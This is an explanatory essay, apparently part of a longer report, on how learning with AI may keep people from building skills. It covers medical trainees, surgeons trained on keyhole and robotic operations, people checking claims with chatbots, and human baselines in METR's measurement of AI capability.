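Abdulnour and colleagues' review in the *New England Journal* proposes a method for supervising trainees who use AI, called DEFT-AI. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* gives the full name as diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement. With the woman who had the clot, a supervisor might go through the steps like this:

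1. Diagnosis: the supervisor asks what the trainee thinks is wrong, what else it could be, and what the trainee asked the AI.
2. Evidence: the trainee says which findings point to a clot, which count against it, and how they checked what the AI told them.
3. Feedback: the trainee assesses their own reasoning, and the supervisor responds. It may emerge that the trainee examined the patient's legs only because the AI said to.
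4. Teaching: the supervisor explains the general point, that blood can clot in the leg veins when someone sits still for hours and that the clot can travel to the lungs.
5. Recommendation: they agree how the trainee should use AI from now on. For chest pain, the trainee might write a list first, while still using AI to look up drug interactions.

DEFT-AI works after the trainee has used AI, so it doesn't depend on a ban. But it takes up a supervisor's time on a busy ward, and a trainee who has read the AI's explanation could simply repeat it. The supervisor could make this harder by changing the case, for example by asking what the trainee would think if the same woman had a fever and had not been on a plane.

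Vaishya and Vaish want trainees to reach their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, then compare the two, look for flaws in both and decide. Under guidance described by the AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, students should similarly think for themselves first and check with AI second. This order should preserve the steps that trainees skip in the table above. But it may help less than its supporters expect, since making students work alone first brought no clear benefit in the Berlin reading experiment. The order may matter more for a differential diagnosis, where there is an answer to copy, but this is a guess.

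Other proposals would delay access to AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), which draws lessons for medicine from aviation, suggests restricting trainees' use of AI tools in clinical care until they have basic competence, then monitoring their skills over time. Hospitals can control their own software but not trainees' phones, so a delay would probably work only if trainees agreed with the reason for it.

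Ke and colleagues combine delay with a test. Quinn adapts their three stages for dentistry and pairs each with a form of assessment:

| Stage | Use of AI | What students must show |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Study aid only | Diagnosis and treatment plans with AI disabled, explained aloud or in writing |
| Guided use | Structured exercises | Finding errors in AI-written plans, and comparing their own work with and without AI |
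| Supervised practice | Part of patient care | What they add to the AI's output, plus some reasoning without it |

Students move on from the first stage by showing what they can do alone. This seems better than a fixed date, since some students would be ready earlier and others would not be ready by then. Greengrass would keep these tests separate from the everyday record of how a doctor uses AI. Doctors who expected that record to count against them might hide their doubts from the system, which would make the record useless for helping them learn.

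Many of medicine's existing closed-book exams are multiple-choice, so they may not show whether a trainee can come up with a diagnosis without AI. Like the AI's list, a multiple-choice question includes the right diagnosis, and the candidate has to recognise it. A trainee who had read thousands of AI-written lists might do well. To test whether candidates can produce the diagnosis themselves, the exam would have to give them the woman's age and symptoms and a blank page.

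All of these remedies are still proposals. The support for them comes from learning theory, comparisons with aviation and results from other subjects, not from trials in which trainees who followed the method did better unassisted than trainees who didn't. DEFT-AI and answering first would be fairly easy to test, because a hospital could randomly assign supervision teams to use them. Delayed access is harder to test because trainees already have AI, which also makes it hard to study never-skilling directly. AI-free tests don't teach anything by themselves, but a school that ran them every year would find out whether it had a problem.

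### The case for giving trainees AI

Trainees can only learn from the patients who turn up. In four weeks on a chest ward, a trainee may see thirty cases of pneumonia and no clots in the lungs. Nan Liu, who led the team that proposed the never-skilling mechanism, told Cottingham that AI can give students far more cases than any single hospital or medical school, along with instant feedback at the right level. A student kept away from AI could fail to learn about clots, as could one who lets AI write every list.

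AI can create work for students instead of taking it away, for example by simulating patients. Andy Qiao, a medical student at New York University, told Cottingham that practising psychiatric interviews with AI had made him less anxious before he met real patients. Advocates of staged access would mostly have no objection to this use.

There is also some evidence for letting senior students use AI with real patients under supervision. Xin and colleagues followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital placements, in which they used AI to read scans and make diagnoses. Ong and colleagues report that students who engaged more with the AI later had higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking. Both measures were self-reported, so the result needs to be backed up by a test of diagnosis without AI. The result may also reflect motivation, since keener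 students may engage more with everything.

A more radical objection is that writing differential diagnoses will stop being an essential skill. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. On those figures, a patient might prefer a doctor who copied the AI's answer, and today's models are much stronger.

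But the trial gave the AI a written case, in which someone had already asked the right questions. The woman with the clot did not mention her flight. An AI system might well prompt a doctor to ask about it, and a future one might interview her directly, better than most doctors do. Until then, somebody has to notice what is missing from the information the AI receives. The trial also suggests that doctors don't automatically benefit from an AI that outperforms them. Even qualified doctors scored hardly any higher with its help, presumably because they had the same calibration problem and often could not tell when the AI was right and they were wrong.

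Ong and colleagues compare concern about AI to the fear in the 1960s that calculators would ruin children's arithmetic. They say that fear proved unfounded because schools preserved the core skills and moved the emphasis to higher-order reasoning. But they doubt how far the comparison goes, because AI does some of the judgement and interpretation at the centre of a doctor's work. The calculator is also an odd example to use against staged access, because children still learn to add and multiply by hand before they rely on one, which is roughly what Ke and colleagues want for diagnosis.

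Computer-read electrocardiograms (ECGs), the electrical traces of a heartbeat, are a closer parallel. The machines that record them have long printed a suggested diagnosis beside the trace. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews in which some clinicians worried that AI would make doctors stop practising interpretation, and that juniors "born into that system" would lack certain skills. Others thought that an AI which highlighted the part of the trace behind its diagnosis could teach students to read it. A medical school could find out cheaply which group is right by covering the printed diagnosis for a randomly chosen half of its students and, a year later, asking all of them to read traces without one.

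## Surgeons who never learned the older operation

Surgical training went through a similar change decades before hospitals began using AI tools. Until about 1990, surgeons removed a diseased gallbladder in an open operation, through a long cut under the ribs. *Keyhole* (laparoscopic) surgery, which uses a camera and long instruments that fit through a few small cuts, became standard during the 1990s. Patients recover sooner from it, so the open operation is now uncommon and most trainees get little practice at it. This example shows what can happen over decades when trainees stop learning a skill their teachers relied on, though it isn't strictly never-skilling because no AI does the work.

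### How much open practice disappeared

At two teaching hospitals in San Antonio, residents (surgeons in training) who graduated in the 1980s had performed an average of 70.4 open gallbladder removals. The average fell to 22.4 in 1991–2001 and 3.6 in 2004–2013, according to *Who will be able to perform open biliary surgery in 2025?* (Sirinek, Willis and Schwesinger, 2016). Including operations at affiliated hospitals raises the last figure to 10.2.

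National figures for recent years are similar. *The Rise of Minimally Invasive Surgery* (St John, Caturegli and colleagues, 2020) used US residents' logs of their operations. The table gives averages per resident.

| Operation | Open, 2003/04 | Open, 2018/19 | Keyhole, 2003/04 | Keyhole, 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 13 | 8 | 91 | 122 |
| Appendix removal | 29 | 5 | 18 | 66 |
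| Removal of part of the bowel | 48 | 35 | 4 | 26 |
| Groin hernia repair | 48 | 46 | 12 | 40 |

The logs don't record how much of each operation the resident did. Even so, the residents of 2018/19 had opened the abdomen dozens of times, mostly for bowel surgery. They knew how to open it, but had seldom removed a gallbladder through an open incision.

To graduate, a US resident needed at least 100 basic and 75 complex keyhole operations, but there was no minimum for open ones. St John and colleagues wanted the accrediting body to set one. Some programmes kept more open surgery than others. *Impact of a Simulated Laparoscopic Training Program* describes a three-year residency whose 2012 to 2015 graduates averaged 25 open and 117 keyhole gallbladder removals.

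### Converting in the middle of an operation

To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the short duct that connects it to the main bile duct, without damaging the main duct itself. Inflammation and scarring can make the two hard to tell apart. If the surgeon can't identify them, or can't stop some bleeding, one option is to *convert*, which means opening the abdomen and carrying on by hand. Killoran and de Costa (2024), in *Can open cholecystectomy be taught by cadaveric simulation?*, explain that a surgeon can then feel the gallbladder, free it with a finger and hold the bowel out of the way. (Cholecystectomy is the medical name for gallbladder removal.)

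A trainee in 1985 would have learned the open operation on easy gallbladders first. Surgeons now remove nearly all the easy ones by keyhole surgery, so a young surgeon may do one of their first open removals on one of the hardest patients, partway through a keyhole operation that is already going badly. In *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky (2025) warn that converting to open surgery doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a difficult keyhole operation becomes a difficult open one. They advise young surgeons to call a more experienced colleague.

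Many young surgeons doubt that they could convert a keyhole gallbladder removal to an open one without help. Campbell, Lambrianides and Dulhunty (2018), in *Open cholecystectomy*, surveyed 135 senior trainees and recently qualified surgeons in Australasia. Of those who had taken part in more than 20 open removals, 88 percent felt able to convert without help, compared with 59 percent of the rest. According to Killoran and de Costa, having done more than 20 keyhole removals made no difference to confidence in the open operation, so keyhole practice didn't seem to make up for a lack of open practice.

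*Biliary Surgery During Residency* (Mendes, Sousa and Silva, 2025), a survey in Portugal, found that only 32 percent of residents felt confident doing an open removal, but that figure includes second-year residents. Of the 19 final-year residents who had performed the operation, 12 felt comfortable with it, although 13 of the 19 had done it five times or fewer. Only about 23 percent of the country's residents answered the survey, and confidence is a poor guide to skill, as the medical students who overestimated themselves showed.

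Evidence on patient outcomes is harder to interpret. *A 10-Year Real-world Assessment of Longitudinal Outcomes Following Bailout Procedures* looked at people with severely inflamed gallbladders whose surgeons had to abandon the normal keyhole operation. Bile duct injuries were most common after conversion to open surgery. Abdallah and colleagues cite two smaller comparisons in which 3.3 and 3.4 percent of patients who had open removals had such an injury, compared with none of those who had only part of the gallbladder removed by keyhole surgery.

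Lack of practice at open surgery could explain some of these injuries. But surgeons tend to convert to it when the anatomy is most difficult, so the same patients might have done badly with any surgeon. None of these results compares surgeons who have a lot of open experience with surgeons who have little. A good study would make that comparison among equally sick patients and account for surgeons who trained before 1990 having more experience of every kind.

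### Trainees who watched the robot

Trainees in keyhole surgery lost practice at the old operation but got plenty at the new one, while many trainees in robotic surgery got little practice at the new one either. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with machines, spent two years finding out why for *Shadow Learning* (2018; in print, 2019). Beane compared open and robotic surgery at five US hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. Beane observed 94 operations, lasting 478 hours in total, according to an article by Beane quoted in *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022).

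*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes one senior resident in two operations. In an open prostate operation, the resident and the senior surgeon both have their hands in the patient, and the resident leads. Six months later, in a robotic operation, the same resident sits at a console while the senior surgeon controls the robot's arms from about 15 feet away. The senior surgeon no longer needs a second pair of hands and knows that a trainee would be slower and make more mistakes, so the resident will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of the four-hour operation. If the resident slips, the senior surgeon can take back control by tapping a screen. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery.

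A minority still became skilled, through three habits that went against the official approach to training:

- Premature specialisation: they concentrated on robotic technique early, at the expense of general surgical training.
- Abstract rehearsal: they practised away from patients, for example by studying recordings of expert operations, when their teachers valued practice on real cases.
- Undersupervised struggle: they found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little expert help.

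Some urology residents sought that last kind of practice by rotating into departments where the senior surgeons were less used to the robot. Those surgeons were more willing to hand over the controls, and sometimes asked the residents for advice. They were also less able to notice when a resident's work was poor, so patients may have borne some of the risk. Beane reports that the profession suffered too, because the successful trainees became too narrowly specialised and the supply of experts fell behind demand. Other residents tried to learn both open and robotic surgery in too little time, and mastered neither. In a 2018 article, Beane adds that very few residents learned robotic surgery well, although all the residents were licensed to do it.

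This is good evidence of how trainees lost practice, but weaker evidence of how much skill they lacked. Beane relied on interviews with senior surgeons to identify which trainees were high-performing and which were average. He didn't test anyone's operating or follow their patients. The trainees who broke the rules may also have been more talented or determined than the rest. According to Robohub, Beane's data came from one make of robot and mostly from urology. Training has since changed in at least some places. The University of Colorado now organises console practice time for residents, according to CU Anschutz. But in 2025, SAGES, a US society of keyhole surgeons, still saw a need for structured training and tests of competence in robotic gallbladder removal.

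The robot let the senior surgeon operate without the trainees' help, rather than doing the trainees' work for them. AI could have the same effect on juniors who never use it themselves. Beane relays an example from an investment bank, where senior partners used algorithms to help value companies and left junior analysts to fetch the raw reports. One group ignored this arrangement and worked on the valuations together. This was slower and introduced mistakes, but the juniors learned the whole process, and the group discovered that the software packages they relied on sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

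### The argument for letting a skill go

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and senior executive at the MetroHealth hospital system in Ohio, used to worry that younger colleagues who had trained on keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a complication. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Chehade has changed his mind. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. "History repeats itself," Chehade said in November, though he added that people have to work towards such solutions.

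This is a serious objection to treating every lost skill as a harm. It holds if surgeons rarely need the old operation as a fallback, if some specialists can still do it, and if surgeons can judge keyhole surgery without having learned open surgery.

Surgeons rarely need the open operation for planned gallbladder removals. In *Robotic Care Outcomes Project (ROBOCOP) for elective cholecystectomy*, they switched to open surgery in 1.2 percent of 93,122 keyhole removals and 0.6 percent of 23,581 robotic ones. *Intra-operative gallbladder scoring predicts conversion of laparoscopic to open cholecystectomy*, a study of 504 patients in 16 countries, found that surgeons switched in 22.4 percent of emergency operations, compared with 7.5 percent of planned ones. Surgeons in the United States remove at least 300,000 gallbladders a year, so even a rate of 1.2 percent would mean at least 3,600 patients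 a year.

Better fallbacks have further reduced the need for open surgery, as Chehade suggests. A surgeon who can't safely reach the ducts can remove most of the gallbladder by keyhole surgery and leave the dangerous part behind. In the ten-year study, only 2.1 percent of patients treated this way needed another operation to remove the rest. That second operation was open in 56.4 percent of cases, so about 12 in every 1,000 of these patients had open surgery. Before that second operation, the hospital would often have time to find a surgeon who was good at open surgery.

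### Who can still do it

Having a few experts can be better than having every surgeon try. Abdallah and colleagues cite a review of 88 patients with bile duct injuries in which specialists' repairs succeeded 94 percent of the time and other surgeons' repairs 17 percent. The patients weren't randomly assigned, but only a very large difference between the two groups would explain that gap. If no specialist is available, Abdallah and colleagues advise a surgeon who has injured a duct to leave a drain in place and transfer the patient rather than open the abdomen. Specialists may also need to convert to open surgery less often. *Open conversion in laparoscopic cholecystectomy and bile duct exploration* (Nassar, El Zanati and colleagues, 2021) reports on one surgeon who did 5,738 keyhole removals in 28 years and converted 28.

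A transfer doesn't help a patient who is bleeding heavily in a small hospital. Killoran and de Costa worry particularly about surgeons in regional Australia, who may have to do operations they weren't trained to do. There may also be fewer experts. A surgeon who finished training in 1990 at 32 would now be 68, and *Open Cholecystectomy for the New Learner* links the decline in open operations available to trainees partly to the retirement of senior surgeons.

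Somebody therefore has to keep teaching the operation deliberately. Killoran and de Costa's course in Cairns includes an hour and a half of practice on donated bodies. All 25 participants and tutors they surveyed found this helpful, but only 68 percent thought it was a good way to learn to tie off the duct and artery separately. Nobody tested whether the participants could do the operation afterwards. *Flight rules for clinical AI* mentions similar drills in which eye surgeons rehearse a rare complication called vitreous loss, though hospitals tend to run them irregularly.

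### Judging keyhole surgery without the older skill

Bile duct injuries happen mainly because the surgeon mistakes one duct for another. Keyhole surgeons have their own method of preventing this, the *critical view of safety*. Before cutting anything, they clear the tissue around the ducts, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver and check that exactly two structures, one duct and one artery, enter the gallbladder. A surgeon can learn this without ever doing an open removal.

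Abdallah and colleagues cite a study in which the injury rate stayed steady over time. It counted 183 injuries among 17,684 procedures in which doctors examined or treated bile ducts with an endoscope. If open experience were essential for judging keyhole work, the rate should have risen as that experience disappeared. This is weak evidence, because the number of endoscopic procedures can change for other reasons.

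Surgeons who lack open skill may also misjudge when to give up on keyhole surgery, carrying on too long because they are afraid of the open operation. Mannino, Toro and colleagues (2019), in *Open conversion for laparoscopically difficult cholecystectomy is still a valid solution*, call the balance between the risks of carrying on and of converting an unresolved problem. When asked what they would do first if they couldn't get the critical view, 11 percent of the Portuguese residents chose to convert and 64 percent chose a partial keyhole removal. Abdallah and colleagues also recommend partial removal, so the residents may have been choosing the right operation rather than avoiding open surgery.

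### Who decides where to cut

The surgeons who never learned the open operation still had to learn surgical judgement. A camera and long instruments change what surgeons see and feel, but surgeons still have to identify the duct themselves. A resident who takes part in 122 keyhole removals has to look for it 122 times and can practise deciding, under supervision, whether it is safe to cut. The American College of Surgeons reports advice to pause just before cutting and look again.

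A trainee who asks AI for a differential diagnosis and accepts it has let the AI make the judgement. When keyhole surgery replaced open surgery, residents had a new way to practise judgement, but a trainee who delegates diagnosis may get no practice at it unless a teacher adds some. Chehade's example is therefore reassuring about skills such as opening the abdomen to remove a gallbladder, but much less reassuring about recognising what is wrong with a patient.

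Beane's trainees in robotic surgery were closer to someone who delegates. They sat at a console and watched an expert decide where to cut, and most of them still didn't become competent.

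## People learning to check claims with AI

People who use AI to decide whether a claim is true may not learn to check claims themselves, and they need that skill to notice when the AI is wrong. Surgeons, by contrast, can learn to judge a keyhole operation without ever having learned the open one. In the studies so far, AI often improved people's judgements while they had it but produced little or no measurable lasting skill. No published trial has yet cleanly compared learning to check claims with AI and learning to check them alone.

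An early experiment shows why the skill matters. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked 2,159 US adults to judge 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labelled 4 true headlines false and gave no definite verdict on the other 13.

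On average, people who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw none. The share of people who believed a true headline was about 13 percentage points lower when ChatGPT wrongly called it false, and the share who believed a false headline was about 9 points higher when ChatGPT was unsure about it. Fact-checks by humans did help. Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. The experiment measured people's judgement only while the fact-checks were on screen, so it can't show what anyone learned.

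### Four weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied whether people learned over a month. They recruited 105 adults in the US and UK for sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and analysed the 67 who finished all three and passed the attention checks. Each item was a news headline with a picture, either real or made by AI.

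In each session, participants first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds per item and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o with a web search and was instructed to persuade people of the right answer.

| What the researchers compared | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same items, before and after the discussion | +21.3 points |
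| Items judged before using AI, week 0 to week 4 | −6.8 points (could be chance) |
| New items judged straight after using AI, week 0 to week 4 | −15.3 points |

The gain in the first row is in how well people did with the chatbot's help. Rani and colleagues had tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the 6 it got wrong, so people could do well by agreeing with it. When people's first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81 percent of conversations.

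The second row is the best evidence about lasting skill because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. The true change could be anywhere from a 15-point fall to a 2-point rise, so there was no sign that the conversations had taught people to spot fakes.

The fall in the third row is harder to explain. It came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy dropped by about 26 points over the four weeks. Rani and colleagues suggest that people became tired or dependent on the chatbot within a session and partly recovered before the next one. That explanation requires the fall after AI use to be larger than the fall before it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference at 8.5 points, give or take 12, so it could easily be due to chance.

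The researchers acknowledge that a comparison group doing the same sessions without AI would have helped. They spread the 49 remaining items across the three sessions, and the fakes in week 4 may have been harder. That would explain why accuracy fell on fakes but not on real items. If so, a group without AI would also have done worse in week 4. Without such a group, the study can't show whether the chatbot damaged a skill, prevented people from learning one, or did neither.

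The participants' accounts don't settle the question. The researchers sorted participants into five types by how their comments changed, including 18 "progressive learners" who came to trust the AI and 14 "dependency developers" who became passive. But the researchers use the same participant and quotations to illustrate both the dependency developers and a third type, the "growing skeptics", so the boundaries between the types are doubtful.

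### A chatbot that asked questions first

Rani and colleagues also looked at what the chatbot did in each conversation. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards. The evidence is weak because the link was barely statistically significant and the researchers tested many such links. They suggest that a chatbot that asks questions might teach more than one that argues for an answer.

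Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a chatbot of this kind in the US, India and Singapore. They randomly assigned people to use the chatbot or to receive links to sources, a written fact-check or unrelated news. The false items were genuine photographs with misleading captions. The chatbot took people through five steps, such as comparing the picture with the caption and checking the source, and gave its verdict only at the end.

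Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better at telling true from false than the group that saw unrelated news, by about 0.10 standard deviations. A week later, 2,142 people judged items without help, and none of the three kinds of fact-check had a lasting advantage.

Jaidka and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot group declined more than the comparison group during that week, by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. This result is borderline (a gap that large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time). The chatbot group had begun the week about 0.07 points ahead, so a relative fall of 0.10 would leave the two groups almost level. The simplest reading is that a small gain faded, which is not a sign of lost skill. The results look worse in India, where the decline also appeared on claims the chatbot had never discussed, but a formal test found no clear difference between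 countries.

So asking questions first wasn't enough to teach a lasting skill, at least in one session. But the comparison group read unrelated news, so the experiment can't show whether people would have learned more by checking the same claims themselves.

### Two measures of what practice leaves behind

Trattner proposed a way to run these comparisons in a September 2026 working paper. It defines two quantities that are easy to confuse.

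The *epistemic transfer effect* (ETE) compares what people can do later, without AI, after two different kinds of practice:

ETE(A, B) = D(A) − D(B)

D(A) is the average accuracy of people who had practice A when they check new claims after a delay and without AI. D(B) is the same measure for practice B. If A is practice with AI and B is practice without it, a negative ETE measures never-skilling.

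The *tool-removal cost* (TRC) compares performance with and without the AI at a single moment, after the same practice:

TRC(A) = W(A) − N(A)

W(A) is average accuracy with the tool and N(A) is average accuracy without it. A person can judge a claim for the first time only once, so researchers have to switch the tool on or off at random and compare averages.

A large TRC doesn't by itself show that people have lost a skill. If a group scores 90 percent with the tool and 70 percent without it, its TRC is 20 points, whether its unassisted score rose from 60 or fell from 80. The TRC would also grow if the company improved the tool and the users' own skill stayed the same. Trattner admits that "cost" is a misleading name for it. A negative ETE doesn't show a loss either, since both groups may have improved.

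### Four groups and an invented result

Trattner's protocol randomly assigns people to four groups:

- Answer first: the AI gives its verdict and explanation before people judge the claim.
- Evidence first: the AI shows the evidence, people make an initial judgement, and only then do they see the same verdict and explanation.
- Practice without AI: people check similar claims themselves, with the same other resources.
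- No extra practice: people spend the same amount of time on something unrelated.

Right after practice, people in the two AI groups judge more claims, with the AI switched on or off at random. These judgments give the TRC. Then, 7 to 14 days later, everyone judges new claims without AI. The claims are new so that people can't do well just by remembering earlier verdicts. The test is delayed because early gains can fade, as the gain from Jaidka and colleagues' chatbot did.

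Some of the new claims should also come from other subjects. Someone who practised on health claims may have learned to ask who ran a study, which would help with climate claims, or may have learned only some facts about vitamins.

The table shows how the results might look.

| Group (invented numbers) | With AI, after practice | Without AI, after practice | New claims ten days later, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
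| Answer first | 88% | 66% | 64% |
| Evidence first | 88% | 70% | 67% |
| Practice without AI | – | – | 72% |
| No extra practice | – | – | 58% |

For the answer-first group, the TRC is 88 − 66 = 22 points. The ETE is 64 − 58 = +6 points compared with no extra practice and 64 − 72 = −8 points compared with practice without AI. For the evidence-first group, the TRC is 18 points and the ETEs are +9 and −5 points, respectively. As with the trainees practising diagnosis, whether the tool helped depends on what people would otherwise have done.

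Trattner uses the term *verification on loan* when a tool clearly helps people while they use it, but they later perform the same without it as a comparison group. The label can describe a good result, even though it sounds like a criticism. If the evidence-first group had scored 72 percent ten days later, its accuracy would count as "on loan" relative to practice without AI, although its members would have learned as much as the people who practised alone. Researchers also need enough data to show that the two groups are nearly equal, because a study may find no difference only because it was too small.

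### The closest real study

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 961 US adults in four groups much like Trattner's. Two groups used a fact-checking system called Althea, which helped one group explore the evidence in steps of their choice and gave the other a verdict with its sources. A third group checked the claims themselves, and a fourth read unrelated news. The first session typically took 14 minutes.

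| Group | First session | Never-seen claims ten days later, no help |
|---|---|---|
| AI, exploring evidence | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| AI, verdict and sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Compared with the unrelated-news group, the ETE was −2.7 points for one version of Althea and −0.6 for the other. People were randomly assigned to these three groups, so this part of the study is fairly solid. They did far better while they had the AI, but ten days later there was no sign that they had learned to check new claims. The intervals are wide, however, and the second version could have raised later accuracy by about 7 points or lowered it by about 8.

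The ETEs were −18.4 and −16.3 points relative to people searching on their own. Churina and colleagues conclude that unaided practice is more likely to produce lasting improvement. The AI users missed a great deal of learning if these figures are right, but there are several reasons to doubt them.

The researchers added the own-search group later and did not randomly assign people to it. Only 46 percent of that group came back for the second session, compared with 67 to 75 percent of the other groups. When the researchers removed enough of its top scorers to allow for this, its average score fell to between 63 and 67 percent, which was no longer clearly better than the other groups. The later start might also have raised the group's scores, because the material included recent rumours and more people may have heard the truth about them by then.

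The advantage is suspiciously large. People who had searched the web in the first session did just as well ten days later on unfamiliar claims with no tools. A few minutes of searching, without being told the right answers, seems unlikely to teach that much. Perhaps some people kept searching at home when they weren't supposed to. The practice may also have involved AI, because the instructions invited people to use whatever websites and tools they normally would, which for many people in 2025 included a chatbot.

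### Trattner's own illustration

Trattner's working paper reports some results from a study of health claims, mainly to show how easily such a study can go wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 552 US adults to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources, and gave them ten practice claims. A median of eight days later, 474 returned to judge 16 new claims. They had cards summarising the evidence, but no AI verdict.

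Immediately after practice, the answer-first group got 88.6 percent right with the AI and 69.2 percent without it. The evidence-first group got 92.1 and 64.3 percent. These gaps of about 19 and 28 points look like TRCs, but the testing order may have affected them because everyone judged four claims with the AI and then four without it. Tiredness may have caused some of the drop, and practice may have hidden a larger one. Switching the AI on and off in random order would have avoided this problem.

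The later test was also inconclusive. The odds of a correct answer were about 21 percent lower in the evidence-first group than in the answer-first group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent lower to almost equal. For example, if the answer-first group got 75 percent right, the evidence-first group would get about 70 percent right. If judging a claim before seeing the verdict helps people learn, the evidence-first group should have done better, but the difference could be due to chance. The data were also too imprecise to show that the two groups were nearly equal.

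Every group in the study had extra practice, so the study can't show whether either AI group learned anything. It also can't show whether anyone got worse, because the later claims were different from the practice claims and may not have been equally hard.

### An assistant that is always right

The assistant in Trattner's study showed only correct verdicts, and Rani and colleagues kept only items that their chatbot had got right. This is a fair test of good advice, but it may be a poor way to teach checking. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) argues that people learn to judge evidence mainly by examining it themselves, and that they have little reason to do so if the AI never seems to be wrong.

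Suppose someone claims that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The AI correctly says that the evidence is insufficient. A person can copy that verdict without reading about the trial. But if they're asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict, they have to notice that the participants were the wrong people for this claim. They may then remember to check who took part in a trial when they judge claims about a reading app or a diet.

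The theory includes a simple formula for how reliable an assistant seems:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + correct verdicts seen) / (κ + all verdicts seen)

The number κ (kappa) is the weight a person gives to what they have been told about the AI's accuracy, measured in verdicts. Suppose someone is told that the AI is right 80 percent of the time and gives this the same weight as seeing 10 verdicts. After they see 20 verdicts, all correct, their estimate is (10 × 0.8 + 20) / (10 + 20), or about 93 percent. The warning now has much less influence, and the theory predicts that they will check less. A general notice that AI can make mistakes, with no error rate, would probably lose its influence faster.

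Trattner therefore predicts that people may learn more from an assistant they believe can make mistakes, even if it never does, and calls this the *accuracy paradox*. The advantage should disappear when the task already forces them to check. The prediction assumes that everyone gets a correct explanation afterwards, and that reading it without having checked teaches little. The second assumption could fail for beginners, who often learn well from worked examples. Some people also keep copying an assistant after seeing it make mistakes, so believing it is fallible may not make them check.

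So far, Trattner has tested the theory only in computer simulations. No full trial has validated the four-group framework either, so its two measures may be unreliable or poor indicators of how people judge claims outside a study. The trials would have to be large. Trattner estimates that it would take about 530 people in each group to show that doubt about the AI changes later accuracy by less than 2 points when people have to check anyway.

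## Whether future AI evaluators will have an unassisted baseline

An *evaluator* is a person who judges whether an AI system's output or behaviour is correct, good or safe. Like people who learn to check claims with a chatbot, evaluators who learn the job with AI may never find out how well they could do it alone. They would then lack an *unassisted baseline*, a known level of a person's or group's skill without AI that can be compared with AI-assisted work or an AI system.

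An unassisted baseline can serve as a yardstick for how capable an AI system is, a comparison group for measuring how much AI helps people, or an independent way to notice an AI system's mistakes. So far, there is little sign that evaluators lack the skill for any of these uses, but there is already a shortage of people willing to work without AI.

### Measuring AI in human working hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by their *time horizon*. If an AI agent has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To calculate this, METR pays people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities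 are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They are new to each task, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledged that top engineers would be faster.

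METR generally gives the people it times the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. This description leaves open whether they can also ask a chatbot for help, which would change the unit of measurement. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours alone and four hours with AI. An agent that succeeds at such tasks half the time has a horizon of eight hours if METR times people working alone, but four hours if it times people working with AI. If better tools cut the assisted time to two hours next year, the horizon based on assisted times would also fall to two hours, although the agent hadn't changed.

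Never-skilling would cause the opposite error. People who had never learned to program well alone would take longer to finish the tasks, so the tasks would look harder and the agents more capable. This could start to matter in 2028. If METR keeps hiring people with about five years' experience, the typical recruit from then on will have started work after ChatGPT came out.

Human task times can contain quite large errors and still be useful for measuring AI progress, though. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, so that error equals a little over four months of AI progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the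 analysis.

An error that grew over time would do more damage. If people who trained before AI had timed the short tasks, and less skilled successors had timed the long ones, the long tasks would look even longer and AI progress would look faster than it is. If METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a related bias would run in the other direction, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

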